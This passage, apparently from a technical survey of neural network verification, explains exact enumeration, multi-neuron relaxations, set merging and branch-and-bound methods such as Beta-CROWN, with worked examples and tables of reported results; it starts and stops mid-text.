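Some input produces all the required outputs if and only if the formula has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve every such formula quickly.

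The construction uses one input for every logical variable, so the difficulty grows with the number of inputs. This is consistent with the count of reachable patterns. For a fixed number of inputs and layers, enumeration takes time polynomial in the network's width, although the exponent may be impractically large. The theorem is a worst-case result and doesn't establish how hard trained networks are to verify.

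### Where each method stops

These run times, from papers published between 2017 and 2021, give an idea of the range of both methods. They were measured on different machines and problems, so they can't be used to rank the tools.

| Method | Source | Problem | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enumeration with stars | Tran and colleagues | Digits, all 784 pixels vary, 140 ReLUs | Solved within an hour |
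| Enumeration with stars | Tran and colleagues | The same, 250 ReLUs | Not solved within an hour |
| Enumeration (nnenum) | Bak and colleagues | ACAS Xu, whole input space, 300 ReLUs | Violation found after 5,948 s |
| Enumeration with stored faces | Yang and colleagues | Colour photographs, one pixel varies | 2.7 million pieces in 2,930 s |
| Mixed-integer query | Tjeng and colleagues | Digits, all pixels vary by up to 0.1, robust training | 3.5 s per image on average |

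Enumeration works best for networks with few inputs. The ACAS Xu networks have five inputs, and four of the ten published properties cover input regions small enough for nnenum to check on all 45 networks. When a property covers the entire input space, the number of activation patterns rises to hundreds of millions. If every pixel of an image can vary, even 250 neurons can be too many for enumeration.

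Exact verification can run out of memory as well as time. On Yang and colleagues' photographs, NNV's exact mode finished only for a change of 0.01 and exhausted 128 GB at 0.05 and above. In convolutional networks, max-pooling layers, which pass on the largest of several neighbouring values, cause additional splits. Tran, Bak and colleagues (2020) also estimate in *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* that finding exact ranges for one layer of 224 × 224 × 32 values would take about ten hours at 0.01 seconds per linear program. They therefore use faster bounds first to rule out most values.

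The difficulty of a solver query depends more on the number of unstable neurons than on the size of the network. Tjeng and colleagues could verify properties of networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs because most of the ReLUs were stable for the permitted changes. For one digit classifier and changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, they found a violation for 4.38% of test images and proved that none exists for the rest. But Salman and colleagues' exact solver often ran out of time on networks with only 200 hidden neurons.

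An exact result is most valuable where the merged bounds are loose. For a network with 140 ReLUs, Tran and colleagues looked for the largest change per pixel that can't alter the label of one image. Enumeration gave 0.0036, while a single star that uses the triangle relaxation for every neuron guaranteed only 0.00269, and DeepPoly 0.00255. The merged methods failed to certify at least a quarter of the safe range, but they gave an answer for the networks with 250 to 4,000 neurons on which enumeration ran out of time.

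## Merging cases in small groups

A verifier can enumerate the cases of a few neurons, merge the results, and continue with the merged set. This is a compromise between solving every activation pattern separately and merging them all at once. A network with 30 unstable neurons has up to about a billion patterns, but if the verifier handles the neurons in ten groups of three, it solves only 8 cases per group, or 80 in total. Each merge loses precision, but usually less than merging each neuron's two phases separately.

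### One constraint for two neurons

In the example network, z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2, both inputs lie between −1 and 1, and y = a1 + a2. The upper lines of the two triangle relaxations add up to a1 + a2 ≤ 2 + (z1 + z2)/2, which proves only y ≤ 3. But z1 and z2 can't both be large, because |z1| + |z2| is at most 2. Over this diamond a stronger constraint holds:

a1 + a2 ≤ 1 + (z1 + z2)/2.

Checking the four corners is enough. The left side is convex in z1 and z2 and the right side is linear, so their difference is largest at a corner.

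| Corner (z1, z2) | a1 + a2 | 1 + (z1 + z2)/2 |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| (0, 2) | 2 | 2 |
| (−2, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (0, −2) | 0 | 0 |

Since z1 + z2 = 2·x1, the constraint gives y ≤ 1 + x1 ≤ 2. The bound of 2 is the exact maximum of y, and it proves y ≤ 2.5 without a split.

A verifier can find the joint constraint by enumerating the four activation patterns, which cut the diamond into four triangles. The ReLUs are linear on each triangle. The convex hull of the resulting points (z1, z2, a1, a2) has five corners, and five inequalities describe it: a1 ≥ 0, a1 ≥ z1, a2 ≥ 0, a2 ≥ z2 and the joint constraint. The old upper lines follow from these five, and no convex relaxation of this layer can be tighter than the hull.

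The gain comes entirely from restricting z1 and z2 to the diamond. If the verifier had only the bounds −2 and 2 for each sum, it would have to allow z1 = z2 = 2, where the joint constraint fails (4 is greater than 3). When two sums vary independently, the hull of the pair is the product of their two triangles, so enumerating the four cases together adds nothing.

### From two neurons to k

kPoly, a 2019 verifier by several of the developers of DeepPoly, applies this idea to groups of k neurons in the same layer:

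1. It bounds the combinations c1·z1 + … + ck·zk in which every coefficient is −1, 0 or 1. There are 3^k − 1 of them, leaving out the one with only zeros. For the example pair, the eight bounds describe the diamond exactly.
2. It cuts the resulting region into up to 2^k pieces, one for each combination of signs, and applies the ReLUs to each piece.
3. It computes the convex hull of all the pieces, which lies in 2k dimensions.
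4. It adds the hull's inequalities to the linear program for the network.

Step 3 limits the group size because the time needed to compute an exact convex hull grows quickly with the dimension. PRIMA, a verifier from 2022, computes an approximation that contains the hull. It splits the region one neuron at a time, bounds the outputs on each part, and joins the parts with an algorithm that skips some of the work of an exact join. The resulting constraints may be a little looser than exact ones but remain sound. PRIMA also lets groups overlap, with a limit on how many neurons two groups may share. WraLU, a method from 2024, instead uses the ReLUs' linear pieces as the lower faces of its approximation and constructs upper faces that adjoin them.

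### What a larger group buys

A variation on the example shows the effect of group size. Suppose a layer has 12 neurons whose sums satisfy |z1| + … + |z12| ≤ 2, and the output adds up all 12 ReLUs. The true maximum is 2. The outputs of a group of g neurons add up to at most 1 plus half the sum of the group's inputs. Adding these joint constraints for 12/g separate groups gives an upper bound of 12/g + 1.

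| Neurons per group | Groups | Sign cases in total | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 24 | 13 |
| 2 | 6 | 24 | 7 |
| 3 | 4 | 32 | 5 |
| 4 | 3 | 48 | 4 |
| 6 | 2 | 128 | 3 |
| 12 | 1 | 4,096 | 2 |

Small groups remove most of the error here, and the last step, from 3 to 2, multiplies the number of cases by 32.

Adding overlapping groups doesn't always tighten the bound. The 12 neurons form 66 pairs, but using all 66 gives the same upper bound of 7 as using six disjoint pairs. If every sum is 1/6 and every relaxed output is 7/12, all the pair constraints hold and the output is still 7. Overlap does help with three neurons, where one pair and one single neuron give an upper bound of 3, while all three pairs give 2.5.

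### What joint constraints can and cannot express

For a network with one hidden layer, a group that contains the whole layer always gives the exact output range, because the output is a linear function of the hidden values, and a linear function reaches its maximum over a convex hull at one of the original points.

The triangle relaxation can't exactly bound networks that compute the maximum of two numbers. If both inputs lie between 0 and 1, a network can compute the maximum as a1 + a2, where a1 = ReLU(x2) and a2 = ReLU(x1 − x2). All values the network can produce from these inputs satisfy a1 + a2 ≤ 1, so the joint convex hull of the two ReLUs does too. This gives an upper bound of 1, compared with 1.5 from the triangle relaxation.

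The problem returns in deeper networks, as in the earlier example by Mao and colleagues, where every convex set for the hidden layer contains the spurious point (1, 1). Constraints that span several layers can remove the imprecision in such a case, but Mao and colleagues prove that for any fixed number of neurons and layers treated jointly, there is a network for which the relaxation is not exact. They also describe making multi-neuron relaxations exact by adding a polynomial number of suitable ReLUs to the network or by dividing the input set into convex parts.

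Dividing the inputs works quickly on their example, whose output is |u1 − 1| + |u2 − 1| for the hidden neurons u1 and u2. For inputs with x2 ≥ 0, the convex hull of the hidden values is the triangle with corners (0, 0), (0, 2) and (0.5, 0.5), where the output is at least 2/3. The same bound holds for the other half by symmetry. Splitting the input set once therefore proves that the output is at least 0.5, which no convex relaxation of the undivided layer can do.

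### Joint constraints for a few selected neurons

kPoly and PRIMA compute joint constraints throughout the network, which takes a lot of time. Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, compute them for only two or three neurons in each round:

1. DeepPoly computes a range for every neuron.
2. The method bounds the output separately for each phase of every unstable neuron and turns the results into a score. It selects the d neurons with the highest scores from the layer with the highest total. Verifiers already use similar scores to decide which neuron to split.
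3. It sets up constraints of the form ε1(a1 − s1·z1) + … + εd(ad − sd·zd) ≤ t. Each ε is −1, 0 or 1, at least two are non-zero, and the slopes s come from the neurons' upper or lower lines.
4. It computes t for each combination of phases and keeps the largest value, which is valid in all cases.
5. Linear programs use the new constraints to tighten the ranges. The method repeats all steps up to a set number of rounds (ten in the experiments), or until the ranges stop changing.

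In the example network, take ε1 = ε2 = 1 and the upper slopes of 1/2, so the expression to bound is a1 + a2 − (z1 + z2)/2. The triangles give an upper bound of t = 2. The expression equals x1 when both neurons are active and −x1 when neither is. It equals x2 when only the first is active and −x2 when only the second is. None of these exceeds 1, so t = 1, which gives the joint constraint from the hull.

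Fixing the form of the constraints in advance avoids computing the hull, but the number of forms still grows quickly with the number of neurons d. One choice of slopes gives 3^d − 2d − 1 forms, which is 4 for two neurons, 20 for three and 72 for four. This is why Shmuel and Katz stop at three neurons.

Their worked example has four unstable neurons in two layers, and the property requires a non-negative output. DeepPoly computes an output range of −0.15 to 40.1, which is too loose to prove this. Eight joint constraints on the two neurons in the second layer raise the lower bound to 0.1 and prove the property. Adding constraints for the pair in the first layer brings the total to 12 but doesn't change the output range.

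Shmuel and Katz built the method into Marabou and tested it on 344 robustness queries for six digit classifiers with 280 to 800 hidden neurons, with a limit of 235 minutes per query. Only the first bounding pass uses joint constraints. Later passes return to DeepPoly, because repeating the method would take too long. Some of the networks use the leaky ReLU, which gives negative inputs a small slope instead of setting them to zero. The table shows how many queries Marabou solved with each kind of first pass:

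| Network | Queries | DeepPoly only | Few neurons jointly | Nearly all neurons jointly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky ReLU, 5 layers of 100 | 100 | 97 | 100 | 40 |
| Leaky ReLU, 8 layers of 100 | 100 | 33 | 98 | 0 |
| Leaky ReLU, 14 layers of 28 | 36 | 26 | 29 | 0 |
| ReLU, sign and maximum | 36 | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| ReLU, products and softmax | 36 | 10 | 29 | 36 |
| Leaky ReLU and sigmoid | 36 | 18 | 27 | 18 |
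| All | 344 | 202 | 301 | 94 |

The selective method solved 99 more queries than DeepPoly alone, and 65 of these come from a single network. It also made several dozen easy queries slower, because DeepPoly's bounds were already good enough for them.

Treating nearly all neurons jointly usually timed out. The exception is the network with products and softmax, where this approach solved all 36 queries, averaging 6,485 seconds. The selective method averaged 54 seconds on the 29 it solved. The additional constraints can therefore be worth computing if there is time.

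The last column is for Shmuel and Katz's own variant, which groups consecutive unstable neurons, so it doesn't show how kPoly or PRIMA would have performed. Shmuel and Katz leave a comparison with the established tools to future work. The test machines had two cores and 4 GB of memory, which also favours methods that compute little.

### Splitting and joining at every neuron

A verifier can use split-and-join, which pushes sets through the network instead of describing a group by constraints. In *AI2*, Gehr, Mirman and colleagues apply it one neuron at a time, so their verifier joins the active and inactive parts into one new set before moving to the next neuron.

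With zonotopes, AI2 loses precision at both the split and the join. Half a zonotope is generally not a zonotope, so AI2 encloses each part in a larger one, and the join then adds more points. One way to cut a zonotope is to narrow the ranges of its noise symbols. In the example network, where z1 = ε1 + ε2, cutting at z1 = 0 narrows neither symbol, so the enclosure of each part is still the whole diamond. Setting z1 to zero in the inactive part flattens it to a segment inside the diamond, so the join is the diamond again. The second neuron also leaves the diamond unchanged.

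The computed range of y is therefore −2 to 2. The upper bound is exact, better than the 3 that DeepZ and the triangles give, but the lower bound is too low, since y is never negative. The upper bound is exact because the diamond happens to contain the true output triangle and share its longest edge.

Singh and colleagues found that AI2 with zonotopes was slower and significantly less precise than DeepZ and DeepPoly on a digit classifier with 610 hidden neurons. They attribute this to AI2's general-purpose operations, which don't exploit the shape of the ReLU.

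AI2 can also keep up to N zonotopes separate. If there are more than N, it joins the two whose bounding boxes have the closest centres, and repeats this until N remain. Gehr and colleagues tested this on a digit classifier with nine layers of 200 neurons and 60 properties, each allowing the bright pixels of an image to become brighter. Boxes proved 11 properties, a single zonotope 43, and 64 zonotopes 45. They also mention gains at four of the six perturbation sizes, which would require at least 47 proofs, so the exact figure for 64 zonotopes is unclear. Either way, switching from boxes to a single zonotope helped far more than adding more zonotopes.

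The running time of AI2 grows polynomially with N, and its runs on the digit classifiers finished within minutes on average. Runs with general polytopes, the most precise shape available, took several days even on the smallest networks.

### Which sets to join

The number of sets matters less than which ones the verifier joins. The network of Mao and colleagues, whose true minimum output is 1, makes this easy to see. Its four activation patterns produce four sets of hidden values (u1, u2):

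- both inactive: the origin,
- only u1 active: the segment from (0, 0) to (2, 0),
- only u2 active: the segment from (0, 0) to (0, 2),
- both active: the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1).

The lower bound on the output depends on how the verifier combines them:

| Joined sets | Sets left | Proved lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 1 |
| Triangle with origin | 3 | 1 |
| Triangle with one segment, origin with the other | 2 | 0.5 |
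| Triangle with origin, both segments together | 2 | 0 |
| All | 1 | 0 |

Joining the triangle with the origin loses no precision, because the triangle already contains it. Joining the two segments brings back the spurious point (1, 1). No way of merging down to two sets does better than 0.5.

AI2's rule would not reliably find the join that leaves the bound unchanged. The centres of the bounding boxes are (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5), so the triangle's centre is equally close to those of the origin and both segments. Two of these three closest joins reduce the bound to 0.5. The distance between sets is quick to compute but doesn't account for what the next layer does with them.

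*Vertex-based reachability analysis for verifying ReLU deep neural networks* (Zago, Camponogara and Antonelo, 2023) presents a simpler scheme with an adjustable group size d. After splitting a set by activation pattern, the algorithm goes through the pieces in order and merges each consecutive group of d into one convex hull. With d = 3, thirteen pieces form four groups of three, with one piece left over. The method is exact at d = 1 and returns one set per layer if d is at least the number of pieces.

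The algorithm orders the patterns by reading them as binary numbers. For the network above, the order is neither unit active, only u1, only u2, then both. With d = 2, one group contains the origin and the first segment, and the other contains the second segment and the triangle, which gives a lower bound of 0.5. With d = 3, the first group contains both segments and the bound drops to 0. Both values of d leave two sets. Zago and colleagues describe the grouping as a basic example that better heuristics could replace. Their comparison with other tools uses the exact version, so it doesn't show how much time a larger d saves or how much precision it loses.

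The algorithm represents each set by its corners, which makes merging easy. It combines the lists of corners, then solves a small linear program for each point to remove those that are no longer corners. Splitting takes more work because the algorithm checks every pair of corners to find which ones share an edge. The representation also restricts the method to networks with few inputs. A box with five inputs, as in ACAS Xu, has 32 corners, but a box with 784 pixels has 2^784.

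The parameter d doesn't limit the total number of sets, because the algorithm merges only pieces that come from the same parent set. If every set splits into four pieces at each of six layers, exact enumeration ends with 4,096 sets. With d = 2 there are 64, and the number doubles with each further layer. AI2's limit N applies to all the sets together, so their number never exceeds N, however deep the network is.

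### Cases that come from the input

The cases can also be different rotations of an input image. Singh and colleagues use DeepPoly to prove that a digit classifier recognises an image of a 3 at every rotation between −45 and 65 degrees, even if each pixel first changes by up to 0.001. The rotation depends on one angle, but each pixel value in the rotated image is a weighted average of neighbouring pixels, with weights that change with the angle. A box that contains all the rotated images also contains many images that aren't rotations of a 3.

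Their solution adapts trace partitioning, the technique that keeps program executions apart by their history, and it has two levels. They divide the range of angles into batches and run DeepPoly once per batch. Within a batch, they divide the angles further, compute the pixel ranges for each small part with interval arithmetic, and join these ranges into one box. They report four attempts:

| Batches | Parts per batch | Time for pixel ranges | Time for DeepPoly | Proved |
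|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 s | 1.9 s | No |
| 1 | 10,000 | 22.2 s | 1.8 s | No |
| 220 | 1 | 1.2 s | 351 s | No |
| 220 | 300 | 149 s | 330 s | Yes |

The second attempt computes the box for the whole range of angles quite precisely, but fails because a single box is too coarse to represent all the rotations. In the third attempt, each batch covers only half a degree, but interval arithmetic on the rotation formula makes some of the pixel ranges too wide. The successful attempt computes 66,000 sets of pixel ranges and joins them 300 at a time, which leaves only 220 runs of the slower network analysis. The test used one image and a network with 610 hidden neurons, so it shows that the method can work but not how often.

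### Testing a grouping before paying for it

A verifier can often tell in advance whether a group of neurons is worth enumerating. It computes an upper bound on z1 + z2 by back-substitution and compares it with the sum of the two separate upper bounds, then does the same for the other sign combinations. In the example network, the separate bounds add up to 4 and the joint bound is 2, so the pair is promising. If the joint bound equals the sum of the separate bounds for every sign combination, the bounds give no relation between z1 and z2, and the hull adds no constraints beyond the triangles.

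Each added constraint makes every later linear program larger, so it is worth checking whether the output bound improves after each round. A round that adds dozens of constraints without improving the bound only slows the verifier. This can happen because the groups are redundant, as the 66 pairs were, or because the error arises in a different layer. In the second case, moving the group to another layer is more likely to help than making it larger.

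For methods that carry sets, the corresponding warning sign is that the number of sets multiplies from layer to layer while the bound barely changes. Raising the limit then mostly adds running time. The rotation experiment suggests changing one level of the partition at a time, since 10,000 parts in a single batch and 220 batches of a single part both failed, for different reasons.

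## Splitting only where merging loses too much

Branch and bound starts with all activation patterns merged and separates them only where the merged bound is too weak. Its running time depends mainly on how early the cases close, since a case that closes early can cover many patterns.

### Bound, close, split, repeat

The verifier keeps a list of open cases, which at first contains only the original problem. For a property of the form y ≤ c, it repeats these steps:

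1. Take a case from the list and compute an upper bound on y for it.
2. If the bound is at most c, close the case.
3. Otherwise, run the real network on a promising input, usually the one at which the relaxed problem reaches its maximum. If the output exceeds c, report the violation and stop.
4. If the output is fine, choose an unstable ReLU and add two cases to the list, one with that ReLU active and one with it inactive.

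If the list becomes empty, the property holds for every input. In the example network, with x1 and x2 between −1 and 1 and the property y ≤ 2.5, the search runs as follows:

| Case | Upper bound on y | Largest value | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| All inputs | x1 + 2 | 3 | Split on z1 |
| z1 ≤ 0 | z2/2 + 1 | 2 | Close |
| z1 ≥ 0 | z1 + z2/2 + 1 | 3 | Split on z2 |
| z1 ≥ 0, z2 ≤ 0 | z1 | 2 | Close |
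| z1 ≥ 0, z2 ≥ 0 | z1 + z2 | 2 | Close |

The mixed-integer solver built the same tree, with three final cases covering four patterns, but here each bound takes one back-substitution instead of a linear program.

A split can remove a neuron's error without improving the bound, as in the case z1 ≥ 0. The first neuron is now exact, but the bound is still 3, reached at x1 = x2 = 1, where all the error comes from the second neuron.

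The search can end much earlier when the property is false. If the requirement were y ≤ 1.9, the verifier would run the network at x1 = 1 in the first round, get y = 2, and stop without splitting.

*Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* describes the algorithm with three exchangeable parts: the order in which the verifier takes cases from the list, the rule for splitting, and the method for computing bounds. It treats Reluplex and Planet as special cases of this algorithm. Its implementation takes the case with the worst bound first. As in enumeration, the order matters mainly when the property is false, because a good order can reach the violation sooner.

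The other two parts determine the size of the tree. Suppose the first bound is too high by 10 and every split lowers the bound by 0.5 in both halves. The verifier then needs 20 levels of splits, which produce about a million cases. If better bounds or better choices of what to split lower the bound by 1 per split, 10 levels are enough and produce about a thousand cases.

### Putting the split into the bound

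Splitting on z1 fixes the ReLU's phase, which makes the neuron linear, and excludes all inputs on the wrong side of z1 = 0. Back-substitution automatically benefits from the linearity but not from the smaller input region, because its last step maximises a linear expression over the whole input square.

In the case z1 ≥ 0, the verifier may need an upper bound on −z1, for example because a later neuron subtracts a1. Over the whole square, −z1 reaches 2, at x1 = x2 = −1. But that input is outside the case, where −z1 is never positive.

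Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, recover the lost constraint with a multiplier β ≥ 0. Since z1 ≥ 0 in this case, β·z1 is never negative, and adding it can only raise the expression:

−z1 ≤ −z1 + β·z1 = (β − 1)(x1 + x2).

The largest value of the right side over the square is 2·|β − 1|.

| β | Upper bound on −z1 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 |

All five bounds are valid, and the one at β = 1 is exact. With β = 0, the constraint has no effect and the method is the same as CROWN. For a case with z1 ≤ 0, the verifier subtracts β·z1 instead.

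In a deeper network, whenever back-substitution reaches a neuron that an earlier split has fixed, it likewise adds the neuron's multiplier to the coefficient of that neuron's sum and then continues as before. The final bound depends on all the multipliers, and the verifier improves them by a few gradient steps together with the lower slopes of the neurons that are still unstable. As with the slopes alone, it can stop at any time. For fixed multipliers, computation grows with network size as it does for CROWN.

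Multipliers can also combine several splits. Suppose the network has a third neuron with the input x1, and the verifier has fixed the first two neurons as active, so that x1 + x2 ≥ 0 and x1 − x2 ≥ 0. Neither inequality alone shows that x1 can't be negative, which is why nnenum's method of shrinking the box with one inequality at a time missed it. With a multiplier of 0.5 on each,

x1 ≥ x1 − 0.5·(x1 + x2) − 0.5·(x1 − x2) = 0,

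so the third neuron is active as well and needs no split.

Wang and colleagues prove that, for fixed neuron ranges, the best slopes and multipliers give the same bound as a linear program with the triangle relaxation and all the split constraints. Like α-CROWN, the method can give a tighter bound than that linear program by also tuning the ranges. Using separate slopes and multipliers for every neuron's range would create too many variables in a large network, so the neurons of a layer share them.

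### Cases that no input reaches

Ignoring split constraints can make a verifier incomplete as well as slow. Xu and colleagues show this with a network of two ReLUs that both take the same input x between −1 and 1. The output is f = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), which is always 0, and the property to verify is f ≥ 0.

Splitting both neurons gives four cases. If both are active or both inactive, f is exactly 0. If the first is inactive and the second active, f becomes −x, whose lower bound over the whole input range is −1. No input belongs to this case, because it would need x < 0 and x ≥ 0 at once. But a verifier that drops these constraints can't detect that, and since it has no ReLU left to split, it never finishes the proof.

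A linear programming solver detects contradictory splits, so Xu and colleagues call one when fast bounding gets stuck, which in their implementation means 12,000 open cases have accumulated. If the solver closes a case, they check its parent next, because closing the parent removes all the cases below it.

Multipliers make this fallback unnecessary. In the contradictory case, x ≤ 0 holds, so f = −x ≥ −x + β·x, and β = 1 gives f ≥ 0. If the constraints contradict each other by some margin, the bound even improves without limit. A case of the example network that required both x1 ≤ 0 and x1 ≥ 0.5 would satisfy

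y ≤ y − β·x1 + β·(x1 − 0.5) = y − 0.5·β

for every β ≥ 0. With the merged bound of 3, β = 1 already gives 2.5 and closes the case. Wang and colleagues use this effect to recognise empty cases, and they prove that branch and bound with their bounds is complete.

### Bounding many cases at once

All cases of a problem share the network's weights and differ only in the neuron ranges, slopes and multipliers, so a graphics processor can bound hundreds of cases at once in one series of matrix multiplications. Xu and colleagues bound 200 or 400 at a time. A batch can contain the halves of many open cases, or all the cases that come from splitting one case on several neurons at once. Splitting on eight neurons, for instance, gives 256 cases.

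Parallel processing alone didn't help. The table gives average times on two classifiers for the CIFAR-10 photographs. The networks have 3,172 (Base) and 3,756 (Deep) ReLUs, and the time limit was an hour per problem:

| Bounding method | Base, easy problems | Base, hard problems | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programs | 522 s | 2,875 s | 2,855 s |
| Fast bounds without tuning, in batches | 587 s | 3,014 s | 2,999 s |
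| Fast bounds with tuned slopes, one case at a time | 94 s | 1,384 s | 287 s |
| Fast bounds with tuned slopes, in batches | 12 s | 634 s | 82 s |

Without tuned slopes, the bounds were so loose that splitting into more cases hardly improved the overall result. With tuned slopes, the fast method beat linear programming even when it handled one case at a time, and batching made it several times faster again on most problems. The gain was smallest on the hard problems, where 13% still timed out.

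Wang and colleagues report results on a benchmark of 100 problems per network. The first three rows use the same rule for choosing splits (BaBSR), so they differ mainly in how they compute bounds:

| Verifier | Base: time | Base: branches | Base: timeouts | Deep: time | Deep: branches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programs, BaBSR | 2,368 s | 1,021 | 36% | 2,751 s | 401 |
| Tuned slopes, BaBSR | 695 s | 119,523 | 17% | 106 s | 2,455 |
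| Slopes and multipliers, BaBSR | 226 s | 509,609 | 6% | 6.1 s | 205 |
| Slopes and multipliers, filtered smart branching | 118 s | 208,018 | 3% | 5.7 s | 41 |

On Base, the verifier with multipliers explored about 500 times as many branches as the one with linear programs but took a tenth of the time. It handled over 2,000 branches per second, while the one with linear programs took more than two seconds per branch. On Deep, the multipliers also reduced the number of branches, from 2,455 to 205. The developers of the tools in the first two rows measured those times on their own machines, so small differences mean little. Hardware alone is unlikely to explain a factor of ten or more, since the tool in the second row also used a graphics processor.

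### Stopping early

Branch and bound can stop at any time with a valid result. The worst bound among the current cases holds for all inputs, because the cases together cover them all. Wang and colleagues used this to compare splitting with the joint constraints on groups of neurons that kPoly and PRIMA compute. The table shows the share of 1,000 test images for which each method proved robustness, and the limit that an attack places on this share:

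| Network | DeepPoly | kPoly | PRIMA | Branch and bound | Limit from attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 5 layers of 100 | 16.0% | 44.1% | 51.0% | 69.9% | 84.2% |
| Digits, small convolutional | 15.8% | 34.7% | 59.8% | 72.7% | 73.2% |
| Photographs, large convolutional | 42.1% | 45.9% | 48.3% | 51.6% | 55.0% |
| Photographs, residual | 24.1% | 24.5% | 24.8% | 24.8% | 24.8% |

Branch and bound verified at least as many images as PRIMA on all four networks and took less time, for example 15 seconds per image instead of 176 on the large convolutional network. On the residual network, both methods reached the limit, so the comparison doesn't show which is better.

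The first row reflects both splitting and tighter neuron ranges. For the small fully connected networks, the verifier spent 80% of its time budget on mixed-integer programs that tightened some of the neuron ranges, and only then started splitting. Wang and colleagues found the tighter ranges helpful on these networks.

### Splitting inputs or splitting ReLUs

A verifier can also split the input set, for example by halving the range of one input. Each half is still a box, so the same bounding method applies and neither case is empty. Narrowing the input also tightens the ranges in every layer, whereas fixing a ReLU mostly tightens those in later layers.

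The example network has only two inputs, and splitting them works well if the cut is in the right place. The table uses the triangle's upper lines with ranges recomputed for each half:

| First cut | Bounds on y in the two parts | Final cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| z1 = 0 (ReLU split) | 2 and 3 | 3 |
| x1 = 0 | 1.33 and 2.67 | 3 |
| x2 = 0 | 2.67 and 2.67 | 4 |
| x1 = 0.5 | 2.14 and 2.4 | 2 |

Halving the range of x1 is as good as splitting a ReLU, but halving the range of x2 is worse because neither half is proved. The best cut in the table is x1 = 0.5, which proves the property with two cases, but a rule that always halves a range would try x1 = 0 first.

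*Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* compares two rules for choosing which input's range to halve. The simple rule picks the input with the widest range, while BaBSB computes a fast bound for both halves of every input and picks the input whose worse half has the best bound. On 20 of the ACAS Xu problems, which have five inputs, BaBSB needed about a tenth as many cases as the simple rule. On the full set of 188, it solved 98.4% within an hour, while Reluplex solved 79.3% in two hours. Part of this difference may come from the LP solvers, since Reluplex kept its original one and BaBSB used a commercial one that may be faster.

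In the example, BaBSB's criterion ranks x1 and x2 equally, because the worse half has a bound of 2.67 for both. The paper mentions other criteria, such as multiplying the results for the two halves. Splitting x1 improves on the root bound of 3 by 1.67 in one half and 0.33 in the other, while splitting x2 improves on it by 0.33 in each half, so comparing the products of these improvements would favour x1.

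Input splitting becomes ineffective when there are many inputs. A neuron that adds up d inputs between −1 and 1 has a range of width 2d. Halving one input's range narrows the neuron's range from 4 to 3 for two inputs, but only from 1,568 to 1,567 for the 784 pixels of a digit image. Halving every pixel's range once would produce 2^784 boxes. Choosing which input to split also takes longer, because BaBSB tests every one. Splitting a ReLU instead removes that neuron's relaxation error no matter how many inputs it has.

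On digit classifiers with 784 inputs, BaBSB, which splits the input domain, solved only some of the simple problems and did much worse than a mixed-integer solver. Several methods that split ReLUs also failed. Planet, Reluplex, Neurify and a variant that recomputed every range by linear programming after each split solved none of these problems within 100 seconds. BaBSR, which splits ReLUs using a good scoring rule and ranges that are loose but quick to compute, outperformed the mixed-integer solver. Recomputing every range helped on ACAS Xu, where the linear programs are small, but was far too slow here.

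A verifier can split the inputs with any inequality w·x ≤ c and its opposite, not only along an input axis or a ReLU. A ReLU split in the first layer is one such cut, here along the diagonal x1 + x2 = 0. In later layers, the boundary where a neuron switches bends wherever it crosses the boundary of an earlier neuron. A slanted cut leaves parts that aren't boxes, so the verifier has to bring the inequality into the bound with a multiplier, as it does for a ReLU split. Choosing a cut is difficult because there are infinitely many directions and positions. ReLU splits reduce the choice to a finite list, but that list may not contain the best cut, as the cut at x1 = 0.5 shows.

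### Scores that estimate the gain

With thousands of unstable neurons, a verifier can't test every possible split at every step. BaBSR instead estimates how much each split would improve the bound. If a neuron has the range [l, u] and enters the bound through its upper line, with coefficient c, the main part of its score is

|c| · (−u·l)/(u − l).

The fraction is the triangle's error at z = 0. A second part of the score accounts for the neuron's constant term b, whose contribution changes when splitting changes the line's slope from u/(u − l) to 0 or 1. One backward pass through the network computes all the scores.

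In the example, both neurons score 4/4 = 1. Splitting the first neuron does lower the bound by 1 in the inactive case, from 3 to 2, but doesn't change it in the active case. The score also ignores how a split affects other neurons. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* reports that BaBSR did badly on artificial networks where neurons in the same layer are strongly correlated, so that fixing one changes the ranges of the others. BaBSR also lost its advantage on the hardest problems for a digit classifier with 1,226 ReLUs, possibly because the estimates become unreliable after many splits.

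Filtered smart branching, the rule in the last row of the table on Base and Deep, uses BaBSR's scores only to select a few candidates. It then computes the bounds that would result from splitting each one and picks the best. With the same bounding method, it cut the average number of branches from 509,609 to 208,018 on Base and from 205 to 41 on Deep. The running time fell by almost half on Base but barely changed on Deep, where the search was already short.

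### Asking the spurious counterexample where to split

*Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) uses the spurious counterexample from a failed bound to choose the next split. The method scores each neuron by its relaxation error at that counterexample, multiplied by its coefficient in the bound.

Finding the point takes almost no time, because back-substitution has already produced a linear bound on the output. The method sets each input to whichever end of its range makes that bound worst. In the example, the bound is x1 + 2, so x1 = 1. The bound doesn't depend on x2, so the method sets x2 to its lower end, −1, by convention. At (1, −1), the relaxation gives the first neuron an output of 1 for an input of 0, but it is exact for the second neuron, so the method splits the first.

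Only errors on the upper line count towards the score. The verifier can reduce errors on the lower line by tuning its slope, but the upper line changes only with a split or a tighter range.

Li and colleagues illustrate the advantage with two neurons that have equal coefficients and the ranges [−2, 18] and [−4, 4]. At the spurious point, their inputs are 8 and 0, and their errors are 1 and 2. A rule that splits the widest range would choose the first neuron, but the second causes more of the error. The example is evidence against choosing by width, but not against BaBSR. If the constant terms are zero, BaBSR's scores are 36/20 = 1.8 and 16/8 = 2, so it also picks the second neuron.

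They built the rule into α,β-CROWN and compared it with the two established ones:

| Network | BaBSR: branches, time | Counterexample-guided: branches, time | Filtered smart branching: branches, time |
|---|---|---|---|
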